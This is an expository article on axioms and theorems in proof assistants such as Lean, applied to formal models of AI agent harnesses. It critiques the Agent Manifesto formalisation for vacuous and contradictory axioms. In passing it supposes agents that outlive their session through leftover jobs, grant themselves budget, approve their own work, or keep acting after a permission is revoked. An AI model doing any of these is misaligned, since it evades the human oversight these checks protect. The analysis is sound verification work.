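# Machine-checked axioms about AI agents and what they can establish

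## What does it mean to declare an axiom in a proof assistant?

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step of the proofs. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). The Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* lists among Rocq's main achievements a checked proof of the four colour theorem and the verification of CompCert, a C compiler. Researchers have recently begun to write statements about AI agents in the same languages, for example that every session of an agent ends, or that an agent never contacts a server outside an agreed list. They declare many of these statements as axioms, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. A reader can learn more from such a file by knowing which statements were proved and which were only declared, but the wording of a theorem does not always show the difference.

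Users rarely write out a proof in full. They enter tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "solve this by arithmetic", and the tactics build the detailed proof. Tactics can be complex programs, and some have bugs, so a small part of the proof assistant called the kernel checks whether each step of the finished proof follows by the rules of the logic. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

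The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that a proof accepted by the kernel follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared in the file and its imports. It also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

### Four ways for a name to enter a Lean file

```lean
def limit : Nat := 100
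theorem limit_pos : 0 < limit := by decide
opaque nextState : Nat → Nat
axiom next_le : ∀ n, nextState n ≤ n
```

The definition makes `limit` stand for the natural number 100, and the kernel can replace `limit` with 100 wherever the name occurs. The theorem names a proof that `limit` is greater than zero. Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as the elements of that type, so a theorem, like a definition, names an element of a type. The colon in each line means "has the type" or, for a theorem or an axiom, "is a proof of".

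An opaque constant has a name and a declared type, but proofs cannot use its definition. Here `nextState` is some function from numbers to numbers, and no proof can establish which one. Lean requires the type to have at least one element, and tries to find one automatically if the author supplies none. Opaque constants therefore do not risk introducing a contradiction, as the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* explains.

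Axioms have no such safeguard. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of the same manual, Lean requires only that an axiom's statement be well formed. Lean rejects `opaque x : False` because `False` has no proof, but it accepts `axiom x : False`.

An author who cannot or does not want to write down how a system works can combine the last two devices, as in the example, by declaring an opaque constant for the unknown function and an axiom stating what the author believes about it. The axiom then contains nearly everything a proof can use about the function, since very little can be proved from the opaque constant alone.

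### "sorry" and the command "#print axioms"

People often state a theorem before proving it, writing `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean lets them continue, with a warning, and records the gap with a built-in axiom, `sorryAx`. Because `sorryAx` proves any statement, a finished file should not contain it.

A project whose files contain no `sorry` can still rest on any number of axioms. The absence of `sorry` means that nobody left the proof of a theorem unfinished, but an axiom such as `next_le` is declared without a proof, so it needs no `sorry`. A file with a hundred axioms and one theorem may compile without warnings.

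The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, including those that enter through other theorems. For a small function in the manual that finds the next odd number, and that carries a proof of its own correctness, the Lean Language Reference shows this answer:

```lean
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
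```

Lean has three standard axioms for ordinary mathematics. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has one, and Lean's library uses it to prove the law of excluded middle (every proposition is true or false). `Quot.sound` applies to quotients, which group related objects together, and makes the groups of any two related objects equal. The chapter on axioms describes all three as known to be consistent, and a reader can normally ignore them.

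Lean's list of standard axioms also includes `sorryAx` and three axioms that mark proofs relying on Lean's whole compiler as well as its much smaller kernel: `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.ofReduceNat`. Any axiom outside the standard list deserves attention because somebody added it, and a theorem that uses it is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

Rocq's counterpart, `Print Assumptions`, prints "Closed under the global context" if a theorem depends on no assumptions. Its output can include axioms that come with Rocq itself. The Rocq Prover manual gives the example of floating-point arithmetic, where axioms describe the basic operations and the fast evaluation methods assume that the processor follows the IEEE 754 standard.

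### One claim about an agent, written in three ways

To state anything about an agent, one first represents it as a mathematical object, usually a set of states and a transition relation. The relation specifies, for each pair of states, whether the system can move from the first to the second in one step. A relation is more convenient than a function because a state may have several possible successors.

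*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes this kind of agent as a language model inside a control loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until something stops it. The part that chooses the action is called the policy. The software around it, which runs the actions, keeps the state and enforces limits, is called the harness. In a formal model, a state might hold the conversation so far, the files the agent can reach and the number of steps it has left, and a transition might be one pass through the loop.

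The following example keeps only the number of steps left. The claim is that every step lowers this number.

```lean
-- A state is the number of steps a session has left.
def Step (s t : Nat) : Prop := s = t + 1

-- The claim as an axiom, and a theorem that uses it
axiom step_down : ∀ s t, Step s t → t < s

theorem two_steps {a b c : Nat} (h : Step a b) (k : Step b c) : c < a :=
  Nat.lt_trans (step_down b c k) (step_down a b h)

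-- The claim as a hypothesis of the theorem
theorem two_steps_if (down : ∀ s t, Step s t → t < s)
    {a b c : Nat} (h : Step a b) (k : Step b c) : c < a :=
  Nat.lt_trans (down b c k) (down a b h)

-- The claim as a proved theorem
theorem step_down_proved : ∀ s t, Step s t → t < s := by
  intro s t h
  unfold Step at h
  omega
```

`two_steps` shows that anyone who accepts the axiom must also accept that two steps lower the number. Lean doesn't check whether the axiom is true, and would also have accepted `s < t` if the author had typed that by mistake. The statement of `two_steps` looks unconditional because it doesn't mention the axiom, and a reader has to run `#print axioms` to see `step_down` in the list.

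The version with a hypothesis has the same logical content, but it states the condition in the theorem itself, so anyone who applies the theorem must first prove `down`. A false hypothesis makes only that theorem useless, whereas a false axiom is available to every later proof in the file and in any file that imports it. Rocq supports both styles. Its `Axiom` command works like Lean's, while a `Hypothesis`, according to the Rocq Prover manual, lasts only until the end of its section, when it becomes an explicit parameter of everything that depends on it.

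In `step_down_proved`, the claim is proved from the definition of `Step` rather than assumed. The proof uses the arithmetic tactic `omega`, and `#print axioms` will show at most standard axioms. This shows that the claim is true of `Step` as defined, but nothing in the file supports the further claim that a harness in operation subtracts one from its counter at each pass. David and colleagues make the same distinction in their own work. Lean checks their encoded theorems and assumptions, but not whether the software that intercepts the agent's actions catches every action.

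### From contradictory axioms, everything follows

Every theorem is conditional on the axioms its proof uses. This is harmless if the axioms are true. If they contradict each other, the theorems lose all value, because any statement whatever then has a proof. Suppose a file contains both P and not-P. The derivation takes two lines:

1. Not-P means "P implies False", so together with P it yields False.
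2. From False, the rules of the logic yield any statement Q.

The same thing in Lean, where `absurd` performs both steps:

```lean
opaque SessionEnds : Prop
axiom ends : SessionEnds
axiom runs : ¬ SessionEnds
theorem anything (Q : Prop) : Q := absurd ends runs
```

The kernel correctly accepts this, since each step is valid. Q can be "2 = 5", as in a similar example in Lean's manual, or "this agent never leaks a password". The mistyped axiom above would have had this effect, because `Step 1 0` holds by definition and the axiom would then imply 1 < 0, which is false.

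Some contradictions are harder to spot. The manual also discusses an axiom that many programmers would accept, about functions that take a list of elements of any type and return a list of the same type. It states that applying such a function and then changing each element gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. In some programming languages this is a theorem. In Lean, however, excluded middle allows one to define a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. If a list has one element that is not a number, and the change replaces that element with 42, then changing the element first gives the empty list, while applying the function first gives a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two lists are equal, which is a contradiction. The axiom is reasonable on its own, but it is inconsistent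 with one that Lean's users rely on all the time.

### Consistency, satisfying instances and vacuity

Axioms are consistent if no contradiction follows from them. Lean cannot check this for axioms that a user adds, and the lack of a known contradiction is weak evidence. A better method is to give a satisfying instance, a fully defined concrete system in which all the axioms are true. Any contradiction that followed from the axioms would also hold in that system, so Lean's own logic would be inconsistent even without them.

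Suppose `Step` were an unknown relation between natural numbers, and consider two axioms about it. The first is that every step lowers the number. The relation `s = t + 1` satisfies it, and `step_down_proved` is the proof. The second is that every state has a next state, which the relation `t = s + 1` satisfies. Both are plausible things to want from an agent, since a session uses up its budget and the harness always has a next move. But together they are contradictory, because the state 0 would need a next state that is a natural number below 0.

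A satisfying instance shows consistency only for the axioms that someone has checked against it. In *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL*, Kunčar and Popescu (2018) recount an example due to Makarius Wenzel. It uses higher-order logic (HOL), the basis of a family of proof assistants, with a single axiom stating that no type has exactly three elements. The axiom is consistent because HOL has a model in which the size of every finite type is a power of two. But if a user then defines a type with the elements 0, 1 and 2, which is ordinarily harmless, the theory becomes contradictory.

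A consistent axiom can still be vacuous, meaning that it is true for a trivial reason and so rules nothing out. Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, warns that a proof that all widgets are stable is not worth much if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable (Paulson (2025), in *The concept of definition*). Similarly, if one defines `Step s t` to be false for all states, the axiom that every step lowers the number holds because there are no steps. This definition shows that the axiom is consistent, but not that it describes anything one would recognise as an agent. It helps to give a system that fails the condition alongside one that meets it, as *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* does for its one trust assumption.

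### Why users of HOL prefer definitions

Users of Isabelle/HOL and the other HOL systems have customarily avoided new axioms since the 1980s. Edinburgh LCF, an ancestor of these systems, did not distinguish definitions from arbitrary axioms. In its successor, the HOL system, Mike Gordon introduced separate rules for defining constants and types. A new constant abbreviates an expression that already has a meaning. A new type consists of the members of an existing type that have some property, and the user must prove that at least one member has it. Kunčar and Popescu report that the community strongly discourages any axioms beyond these definitions and the few that belong to the logic itself.

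Definitions, unlike arbitrary axioms, can in principle be eliminated from a proof. Kunčar and Popescu prove that definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL do not let users prove anything new in the original vocabulary. So if users could prove False with definitions, they could also prove it in the bare logic, which has a well-understood model.

This protection depends on the proof assistant checking definitions properly, and Isabelle once failed to. In 2015 Kunčar and Popescu found that a user could declare a truth value c without defining it, define a type whose only elements are "true" and c, and then define c as the statement that this type has two different elements. If c is true, the type has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two, so c is true. Isabelle has rejected such circular definitions since its 2016 release, and Paulson notes that no existing user's work was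 lost in the change.

Definitions take more effort than axioms because the author has to write out in full what the theorems are about. Lean's manual therefore recommends axioms for the limited purpose of exploring an idea's consequences before taking the time to construct a model or prove a theorem.

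## Which statements are assumptions about the environment, and which are theorems?

An author can replace axioms about the things they build with definitions, but still has to assume axioms about the things they rely on, such as that an operating system will stop a process on time or that a person will read a warning. A proof about an agent usually needs some assumptions of this kind. Since the 1990s, requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve, has had a method for separating these assumptions from a project's goals.

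### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the method in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguish the machine, which is the computer running the project's software, from the environment, which is the part of the world that matters to the project. The method uses three kinds of statement:

- Domain knowledge, K, describes what is true of the environment however the machine behaves.
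- The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true of the environment once the machine is running.
- The specification, S, describes how the machine should behave at its boundary with the environment.

The aim is to show that K and S together entail R, written K, S ⊢ R. According to Zave, the framework lets us determine exactly what it means to finish the work on requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the software can only switch the motor and read the sensors, so where the car stops also depends on facts about the equipment. The sensor at a floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the specification is to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor turns on, the car stops a quarter of an inch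 below the floor. If a worn brake let the car rise 12 inches after the motor stopped, the car would stop almost four inches too high, although the software would still meet its specification.

Jackson calls K indicative and R and S optative, after the grammatical moods for stating facts and expressing wishes. English often uses the same sentence for both, so "The car stops level with the floor" can be an engineer's report or a customer's demand. Lean doesn't mark the difference either, and an author can declare both with `axiom`. Jackson's definition of K suggests asking whether a statement would still be true if the developers wrote their program badly. If not, it belongs to S or R, and somebody has to make it true.

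### A session limit, worked through

Suppose a team wants every session of its agent to end. The three statements might be:

- K: the operating system kills a process when its deadline passes.
- S: the harness sets a deadline for every session.
- R: every session ends.

Any session has a deadline, by S, and the operating system kills its process at that deadline, by K. In Lean, `hasDeadline s t` can mean that session `s` has deadline `t`, and `goneBy s t` that the session is over by time `t`:

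```lean
theorem every_session_ends {Session : Type}
    (hasDeadline goneBy : Session → Nat → Prop)
    (K : ∀ s t, hasDeadline s t → goneBy s t)
    (S : ∀ s, ∃ t, hasDeadline s t) :
    ∀ s, ∃ t, goneBy s t :=
  fun s => let ⟨t, h⟩ := S s; ⟨t, K s t h⟩
```

The theorem is simple, but it divides the remaining work in two. The team can try to prove S from the harness's code, while K needs evidence about the operating system, such as its documentation and tests. If a session runs past its deadline, either the harness failed to set the deadline or the operating system failed to enforce it.

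Writing the example in Lean also reveals an assumption missing from the English list. K in English is about processes, while `goneBy` is about sessions. A session that has started other processes, or left a job running on a remote server, can outlive its own process. So the team has to assume or make sure that a session does nothing outside its process.

R would not follow from a weaker K. On Unix-like systems, for instance, one way to stop a process is to send it a signal that it may ignore. If K is only that the operating system sends this signal at the deadline, the proof fails, because a session might keep running. An author could declare "K and S imply R" as an axiom, and Lean would accept it. But Jackson insists that R must be deducible from K and S without any further knowledge of the environment. This axiom adds a claim about the environment, in this case that every session stops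 when it receives the signal, and that claim needs its own evidence.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) recommend that designers of AI systems look for the weakest assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can efficiently monitor while it runs. The deadline assumption fits this advice well because a small supervising program can check whether a process has outlived its deadline. Assumptions about people or traffic fit it less well. Seshia and colleagues note that, for a self-driving car at rush hour, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model of the environment should include.

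### Three origins of axioms in the Agent Manifesto

The Agent Manifesto Project has published a Lean formalisation of a set of principles for working with AI agents, mainly on software. By the project's count it contains 55 axioms and 488 theorems, and no `sorry`. Its base theory consists of eight claims, T1 to T8, which the project regards as undeniable and independent of any technology. The project assigns each of them one of three origins:

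| Origin | Claims |
|---|---|
| Environment | T1: sessions end and share no memory. T2: documents, tests and other lasting "structures" outlive sessions. T3: an agent can process only a limited amount of information at once. T7: resources are finite. |
| Natural science | T4: the same input can lead to different outputs. T5: nothing improves without feedback. |
| Contract with humans | T6: humans have the final say over resources. T8: every task has a required level of precision. |

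These labels show where each claim comes from, but not whether it is a fact or a requirement. Several claims are partly both.

The environment-derived claims look most like K, but some also depend on what the builders do. The project justifies its assumption that sessions end by noting that computation uses up finite resources, and it gives session timeouts as an example. But a timeout exists only if somebody has set one, which is a matter for S. Without a timeout, finite resources would not guarantee that a session ends, since a process that keeps reusing the same memory can stay within a fixed limit for as long as the machine has power. According to the project's notes, the end of sessions cannot be derived from finite resources while the transition relation is opaque.

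The project argues that sessions are separate because operating systems isolate the memory of different processes. That isolation is a fact about the environment, but it separates sessions only if the harness runs each one in its own process. Another axiom under T2 is that the "epoch", a version number for the lasting structures, never goes down. The project justifies this on the grounds that version control systems such as Git only add to their history, and it lists destructive rewriting of history among the things that would refute the axiom. But Git lets users rewrite history, so the axiom can be true only in projects that forbid or prevent this.

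The claims from natural science depend on what one counts as part of the machine. The project traces varying outputs to random sampling and to rounding in floating-point arithmetic. A team that rents access to a model has to accept this variation, but one that runs its own model chooses the sampling settings and might try to remove it entirely.

T6 is closest to a requirement, because an agreement sets out what the parties should do. Whether a person can withdraw an agent's permissions depends on how the builders designed the permission system. An agent that raised its own budget would break the agreement, so treating T6 as a fact assumes that this never happens. The project normally states what would refute a claim, but it enters "not applicable" for both axioms under T6. That makes sense for an agreement, which people can break but not refute, but less sense for a premise in a proof, because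 the proof establishes nothing about a system in which somebody has broken the agreement.

### A requirement written as a fact

Outside the base theory, the project has a group of axioms that it labels "hypothesis-derived" and regards as open to refutation. One of them, `verification_requires_independence`, concerns agents that check each other's work. In shortened form:

```lean
axiom independent (g v : Agent) (a : Action) (w : World) :
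  generates g a w → verifies v a w →
  g.id ≠ v.id ∧ ¬ sharesInternalState g v
```

Under one axiom, if agent `g` generated an action and agent `v` verified it, then `g` and `v` are different agents and share no internal state. The project's evidence comes from peer review, financial auditing and software testing, where experience suggests that people are bad at finding their own mistakes. This is a plausible claim about how well self-checking works, and it supports separating the two roles. But the axiom is that self-checking never happens, and it fails Jackson's test because a badly written harness could easily let an agent approve its own work.

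The project then defines verification in a world as sound if an action's verifier is never its generator and shares no internal state with the generator. This restates the axiom, so the theorem that verification is sound in every world follows trivially and rules out nothing further. One can still describe an agent approving its own work, but in this theory the description leads to a contradiction. The theory therefore cannot represent the failure that the principle is supposed to prevent, or distinguish a harness that prevents it from one that doesn't.

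The project describes `verifies` as the act of a verifier, and since the relation is opaque, nothing in the file limits it to proper checks. Reading it as "properly verifies", so that an agent's check of its own work doesn't count, would make the axiom a harmless convention about the use of a word. But someone would still have to find out which checks in a real system were proper.

It would be better to keep the definition of sound verification as R and drop the axiom. S could be that the harness accepts a review only from an agent whose identifier and session both differ from the author's. K would include the claims that agents cannot forge identifiers and that separate sessions share no internal state. The theorem would then be that verification is sound in every state the harness can reach. A harness that didn't compare identifiers would not satisfy S.

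Elsewhere in the same formalisation, the project does describe verification in a way that allows for failure. It defines a record with four yes-or-no entries:

- whether the verifier is shielded from the worker's reasoning;
- whether the worker has no influence on the criteria;
- whether the check runs without the worker's consent;
- whether the evaluator has different tendencies of judgement from the worker.

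Critical work needs a check with all four properties, high-risk work any three, ordinary code changes two, and documentation one. The project proves that a check with only the first property is enough for documentation but not for ordinary code changes. This theorem separates acceptable arrangements from unacceptable ones, which the soundness theorem cannot do. But nothing connects the entries for the four properties to the behaviour of actual agents, so a person or program has to fill them in truthfully.

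### How an axiom becomes a theorem

The project has turned several of its axioms into theorems, which it calls demotion. Having fewer axioms usually leaves less to take on trust, but the benefit depends on how the project removed each one.

The axiom `context_finite` was that every agent's context window, the information it can process at once, has a capacity above zero and is never more than full. The project removed the axiom by changing the type of context windows. The following simplified version leaves out the condition on capacity:

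```lean
structure LooseWindow where
  capacity : Nat
  used : Nat

structure Window where
  capacity : Nat
  used : Nat
  fits : used ≤ capacity

theorem window_fits (c : Window) : c.used ≤ c.capacity := c.fits
```

A `LooseWindow` is any pair of numbers. Constructing a `Window` also requires a proof that the amount used fits within the capacity, and the theorem just returns that proof.

This change can remove a contradiction as well as shorten the list of axioms. An axiom that every `LooseWindow` fits would lead to a contradiction, because one can construct a window with capacity 0 and 1 unit used. The project's notes say the new type makes invalid windows impossible to construct, which suggests that the old type allowed them. If so, the old axiom, `context_finite`, contradicted another of the project's axioms, one that implies at least one agent exists. Giving that agent an overfull window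 would produce an agent for which `context_finite` is false. The project made the same kind of change to its axiom that every task requires a precision above zero. That axiom would have led to a contradiction more directly, because one could have written down a task with precision zero.

The new type does not guarantee that the running system respects the bound. If a harness miscounts and sends a model more text than fits, the provider might reject the request or cut off the beginning of the conversation, which might contain the safety instructions. No value of the new type represents the overfull window, so a program that translates logs into the formal model would have to reject the entry or change the numbers. The assumption that real windows fit is now part of this translation, and `#print axioms` does not list it. The file still contains a companion theorem that an agent with an overfull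 window cannot act. The project notes that this theorem is vacuous, since no agent in the model has such a window.

Seven of the project's axioms turned out to be provable because the formal definition of "measurable" was too weak. The project has seven indicators of quality, such as the quality of an agent's skills or its efficient use of context, and each is an opaque function from worlds to numbers. The seven axioms asserted that these functions are measurable. This was meant to say that some procedure can compute the value from outside observations, but the formal definition calls a function m measurable if there is a function f such that f(w) = m(w) for every world w. Every function satisfies this, because f can be m itself. The project's explanatory text still argues that this choice is unavailable for an opaque function, which is a mistake because a proof can refer to an opaque function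 without using its definition. On 1 April 2026 the project replaced the seven axioms with one-line proofs, and did the same for two similar claims about trust and degradation.

These nine axioms added nothing, so removing them did not weaken the theory. However, a reader who sees "skill quality is measurable" among the theorems may think that somebody has established it. The claim people care about, that logs and benchmarks reveal how good the skills are, is now neither assumed nor proved. To express that claim, the definition would have to restrict f to the observations, for example by requiring that f(log(w)) = m(w), where log(w) is what the system records in world w. This requirement fails if two worlds have the same log but differ in quality. If m is opaque, nobody could prove the requirement without further assumptions, so it would have to be an axiom again, and this time the axiom would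 add a substantive assumption.

A third kind of demotion derives one axiom from another. The project used to assume separately that no agent verifies its own actions. It now proves this from `verification_requires_independence`, which would otherwise imply that the agent's identifier differs from itself. This shortens the list of axioms without any claim losing its meaning. The project could also derive its axiom that an agent sharing internal state with the generator of an action does not verify that action. This follows directly from the second half of `verification_requires_independence`, that generator and verifier share no internal state, although the project's notes describe it as impossible to derive.

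### Is the line only a modelling choice?

The division between assumptions and theorems arguably depends on who is writing the model. Jackson says the terms are relative. For the developers of an operating system kernel, he writes, the kernel is the thing to be built, and the environment includes the programs that will run on it. So "the operating system kills a process at its deadline" is an assumption (K) for the team that writes the harness and a requirement (R) for the team that writes the kernel.

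A formalisation of agents may assume that processes are isolated, while a different team proves this for a particular operating system, as researchers have done for the seL4 kernel under assumptions about the hardware. In principle, the two proofs can be combined. Let H be the assumptions about the hardware, K the isolation of processes, R the harness team's result, and S₁ and S₂ the specifications of the kernel and the harness. If the kernel team proves H, S₁ ⊢ K and the harness team proves K, S₂ ⊢ R, then H, S₁, S₂ ⊢ R. The combined proof no longer depends on assuming K, but it still depends on H, and further proofs can replace H only with other assumptions about the physical world.

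The harness team can rely on the kernel team's proof only if it establishes what the harness team assumed. A proof that processes cannot read each other's memory does not show that sessions have no effect on each other. Two sessions in separate processes can still write to the same file, and one can delete a document the other needs. The Agent Manifesto allows for some of this, since in its English text sessions influence one another through lasting structures. An author who cites process isolation to support a broader claim needs other support for the rest.

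The objection is right that the boundary can move, but once a team has decided what it is building, that decision limits where the boundary can go. A team could reasonably assume `verification_requires_independence` if it buys a harness whose supplier has shown that it keeps authors and reviewers apart. The Agent Manifesto, however, offers guidance to people who are deciding how to arrange the reviewing, and they still have to create that separation themselves.

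## Do the formal axioms say what their English descriptions say?

Each axiom of the Agent Manifesto has an English description, usually with some evidence and a condition that would refute it. The evidence supports the English claim, but proofs use only the formula, which often differs from the English. Several formulas can be proved without any assumptions, and others contradict the project's own definitions.

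These findings are new deductions from the definitions on the Agent Manifesto Project's web page, and the project has not published them. Each finding includes enough detail for a reader to check it by hand. The copy of the page used here is dated 15 April 2026 and shows 18 of the 55 axioms. The project's repository may differ from the page, and no later correction has been found.

Most of the deductions depend on what the project means by a world. A `World` is a record with seven fields: lists of structures, sessions, resource allocations, feedback and audit entries, plus an epoch number and the time. Lean accepts any lists and numbers, so a world's audit log can describe events that never happened. Only the opaque relation `canTransition agent action w w'` connects worlds. It means that `w` can change into `w'` when the agent performs the action. The project defines `validTransition w w'`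 to mean that `canTransition` holds for some agent and some action.

### A session that ends only on paper

The description of `session_bounded` is that sessions terminate in finite time. In a shorter but equivalent form, the axiom is:

```lean
axiom session_bounded (w : World) (s : Session) (h : s ∈ w.sessions) :
  ∃ w' : World, ∃ t ∈ w'.sessions,
    t.id = s.id ∧ t.status = .terminated ∧ w.time ≤ w'.time
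```

It means that for every session in a world `w`, there is a world `w'`, no earlier than `w`, that lists a session with the same identifier and the status "terminated". But `w'` need not be a world that `w` can turn into. To prove the formula, one can simply write down a suitable record:

```lean
{ w with sessions := [{ s with status := .terminated }] }
```

A copy of `w` whose list of sessions contains only a terminated copy of `s` satisfies `session_bounded`. The copy of `s` has the same identifier, and the time is unchanged, which the formula permits. The axiom is therefore true even if every session of the real system runs for ever, so it is vacuous and no counterexample to it is possible. By contrast, *Lean-Verified Handshake*, a formalisation of commitments between AI agents, gives a concrete counterexample to its assumption that an oracle is truthful.

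The project keeps `session_bounded` as an axiom because the transition relation is opaque, but the formula doesn't mention that relation, so its opacity isn't a good reason to keep the statement as an axiom.

Later theorems have the same problem. One of them, `modifier_agent_terminates`, is supposed to show that an agent that changes a structure will disappear and so cannot correct its mistakes. It has the same conclusion as `session_bounded`, so it shows only that one can write down a record in which the session has ended. The project then combines this with the persistence of structures in `ungoverned_breaking_change_irrecoverable`. According to the notes, that theorem needs both the premise that sessions end and the premise that structures persist, but the printed proof uses neither. It concludes that the epoch number does not go down after the change, which could be true even if someone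 fixed the mistake soon afterward.

### Memory and the audit log

`no_cross_session_memory` is meant to express that actions in one session cannot affect the observable state of another. The formula is about the audit log, where each entry names a session and an action and contains hashes of the world before and after the action. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and identical data always have the same hash. The axiom is that if two entries in a log come from different sessions, the hash before one action never equals the hash after the other.

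An ordinary handover breaks this rule. Suppose session A saves a file and ends, leaving the world with the hash 7f3a. Nothing changes overnight, so when session B starts the next morning, the starting hash of its first action is also 7f3a. The axiom is false of this log even if B remembers nothing about A. If somebody had edited an unrelated file overnight, the hashes would differ and the axiom would hold, even with B having access to A's entire memory.

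Including the clock in the hash would avoid the trouble with handovers, since B starts later than A finished. But then the axiom would hold for almost any system, whether or not its sessions shared memory. The hashes of consecutive actions within one session wouldn't match either, which would make them less useful for the project's stated purpose of verifying state transitions.

The axiom also leads to a contradiction. An otherwise empty world can have a log containing two audit entries with different session identifiers, both using the same hash h as their starting and ending hash. For this world, the axiom implies that h ≠ h. The entries also need an agent identifier and an action, which another of the project's axioms, `output_nondeterministic`, guarantees exist.

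The printed axioms imply that either there are no hashes or there is at most one session identifier. Without hashes, no audit entry can exist, and with only one session identifier, there are no separate sessions to isolate. This isn't quite a contradiction, because no printed axiom guarantees that there is a hash or that there are two session identifiers.

### What it means for sessions to share no state

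The description of `session_no_shared_state` is that different sessions share no mutable state and influence each other only through lasting structures, such as documents. In shortened form, the axiom is:

```lean
x₁.session ≠ x₂.session →
canTransition a₁ x₁ w w' →
(∃ u, canTransition a₂ x₂ w u) →
(∃ v, canTransition a₂ x₂ w' v)
```

Under the axiom, if two actions from different sessions are both possible and one of them happens, the other is still possible afterwards.

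This is a much narrower condition than isolation, and in some cases it is also too strict. A better-known definition of isolation is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982 for computer security. Session A does not interfere with session B if removing A's actions from any sequence of actions makes no difference to what B observes. Writing α for a sequence of actions and α∖A for the same sequence without A's actions, the condition is

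obs_B(run(α)) = obs_B(run(α∖A)) for every α.

The formula, the English description and noninterference give different verdicts on three simple cases:

| What session A does | Does the formula allow it? | Does the description allow it? | Does noninterference allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a document that B was about to edit | No | Yes | No |
| Uses up a quota that A and B share | No | No | No |
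| Leaves a password in shared memory, where B reads it | Yes | No | No |

The password case matters most for security, and it is the one the formula misses. B can still do everything it could do before, so the axiom holds even though B now knows something it should not. The formula also allows A to change the result of B's action, because it only requires the action to have some result.

Whether the formula allows the document to be deleted depends on how one models failure. If trying to edit a missing document counts as an action that returns an error message, the action is still possible and the formula allows the deletion. If every attempt counts as an action, all actions are always possible and the axiom is vacuous. The project's axiom `structure_persists` further complicates this case by implying that once any session in a world has the status "terminated", no transition removes a structure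 from the list, even if that session was unrelated to the structure. Since a structure's record includes the epoch of its last modification, an edit that updates this epoch would then have to leave the old record in the list alongside the new one.

Noninterference would need two changes before it could replace the axiom. Goguen and Meseguer defined it for deterministic systems, but a language model can respond differently to the same input, so the definition would have to compare the possible observations, or their probabilities, instead of single outcomes. It would also have to allow influence through documents, which it could do by comparing only runs in which A leaves the same documents for B to read.

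### Human authority over resources

The project assumes that humans grant all resources and can take them back, but neither of the two axioms expresses this assumption. The assumption matters for safety because taking back a permission is one way to stop an agent.

The formula for `human_resource_authority` is that there exists an `Agent` record with the role "human" and the identifier of whoever granted the allocation. An `Agent` is just a record of an identifier, a role, a context window and a current session, and nothing prevents two records from having the same identifier and different roles. One can therefore always write down the required record by combining the identifier with the role "human". This makes the axiom provable, and it would be true even if an AI agent had granted itself the budget.

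According to its description, `resource_revocable` means that a human can invalidate any allocation. The formula requires only that some valid transition leads to a world without the allocation and that some human exists. It doesn't connect the human with the transition, so it could be true of a system in which only AI agents can remove allocations. An easy fix is to replace `validTransition w w'` with the condition that some action of the human can lead from `w` to `w'`.

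Even with this fix, `session_no_shared_state` would create a problem for removing permissions. Every action in the project's model belongs to a session, including one that removes a permission. If that session is not the agent's, the axiom implies that the agent can still do everything it could do before. A person could remove the permission from the list without stopping the agent from doing anything.

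### Claims about quantities that the formulas leave out

As the previous section showed, the project could derive its axiom `shared_bias_reduces_detection` from `verification_requires_independence`. Under the formula for `shared_bias_reduces_detection`, an agent never verifies an action generated by an agent with which it shares internal state.

The English description is quite different, namely that shared biases make a verifier worse at finding mistakes. The formula rules out the check altogether and contains nothing that stands for detection power. To express the description, one could introduce a number d(v, g) for the proportion of agent g's mistakes that verifier v finds. If v shares internal state with g, and u does not but is otherwise similar to v, the claim would be

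d(v, g) < d(u, g).

An experiment could refute this inequality by finding that u does no better than v. The project names such a result as its refutation condition, but the result would neither support nor contradict the formula the project declared.

The project uses the axiom `sequential_exceeds_component` to argue that several agents should work in parallel. Its formula is that if two tasks each take a positive amount of time, the sum of their durations is greater than either duration. This is true of any two positive whole numbers, so Lean's arithmetic tactic can prove it. The project's notes describe it as impossible to derive because the durations are opaque, but the proof doesn't depend on their values. The formula also has no term for the time parallel work takes, and two agents that wait for each other or compete for the same quota may save no time.

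### Two contradictions

One contradiction comes from the project's table of 47 named propositions and their dependencies. The project gives each category of proposition a strength from 0 to 5, and the axiom `dependency_respects_strength` requires that a proposition depend only on propositions at least as strong as itself. But the table lists D8, a design theorem with strength 1, as a dependency of L4, a boundary condition with strength 2, so the axiom implies that 1 is at least 2.

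According to the project's notes, this claim remained an axiom because Lean's automatic check of all cases timed out. The claim is false for only one of the 47 × 47 = 2,209 pairs, L4 and D8. Removing D8 from L4's dependencies would make the claim true, and it could then become a theorem with a faster proof.

The other contradiction is harder to see. The axiom `no_improvement_without_feedback` is that if a structure improves between two worlds, the later world contains feedback from the time in between. The project defines improvement, `structureImproved w w'`, to mean that `w'` contains a structure that is new, or that has a later modification epoch than it had in `w`. The contradiction takes four steps:

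1. `output_nondeterministic` is the axiom that some agent can perform some action with two different outcomes. So at least one action exists, and every action has a target, which is the identifier of a structure.
2. Let `before` be a world with empty lists, and let `after` be the same world with one document added, using the identifier from step 1. Neither world contains any feedback.
3. The document is new, so `structureImproved before after` is true.
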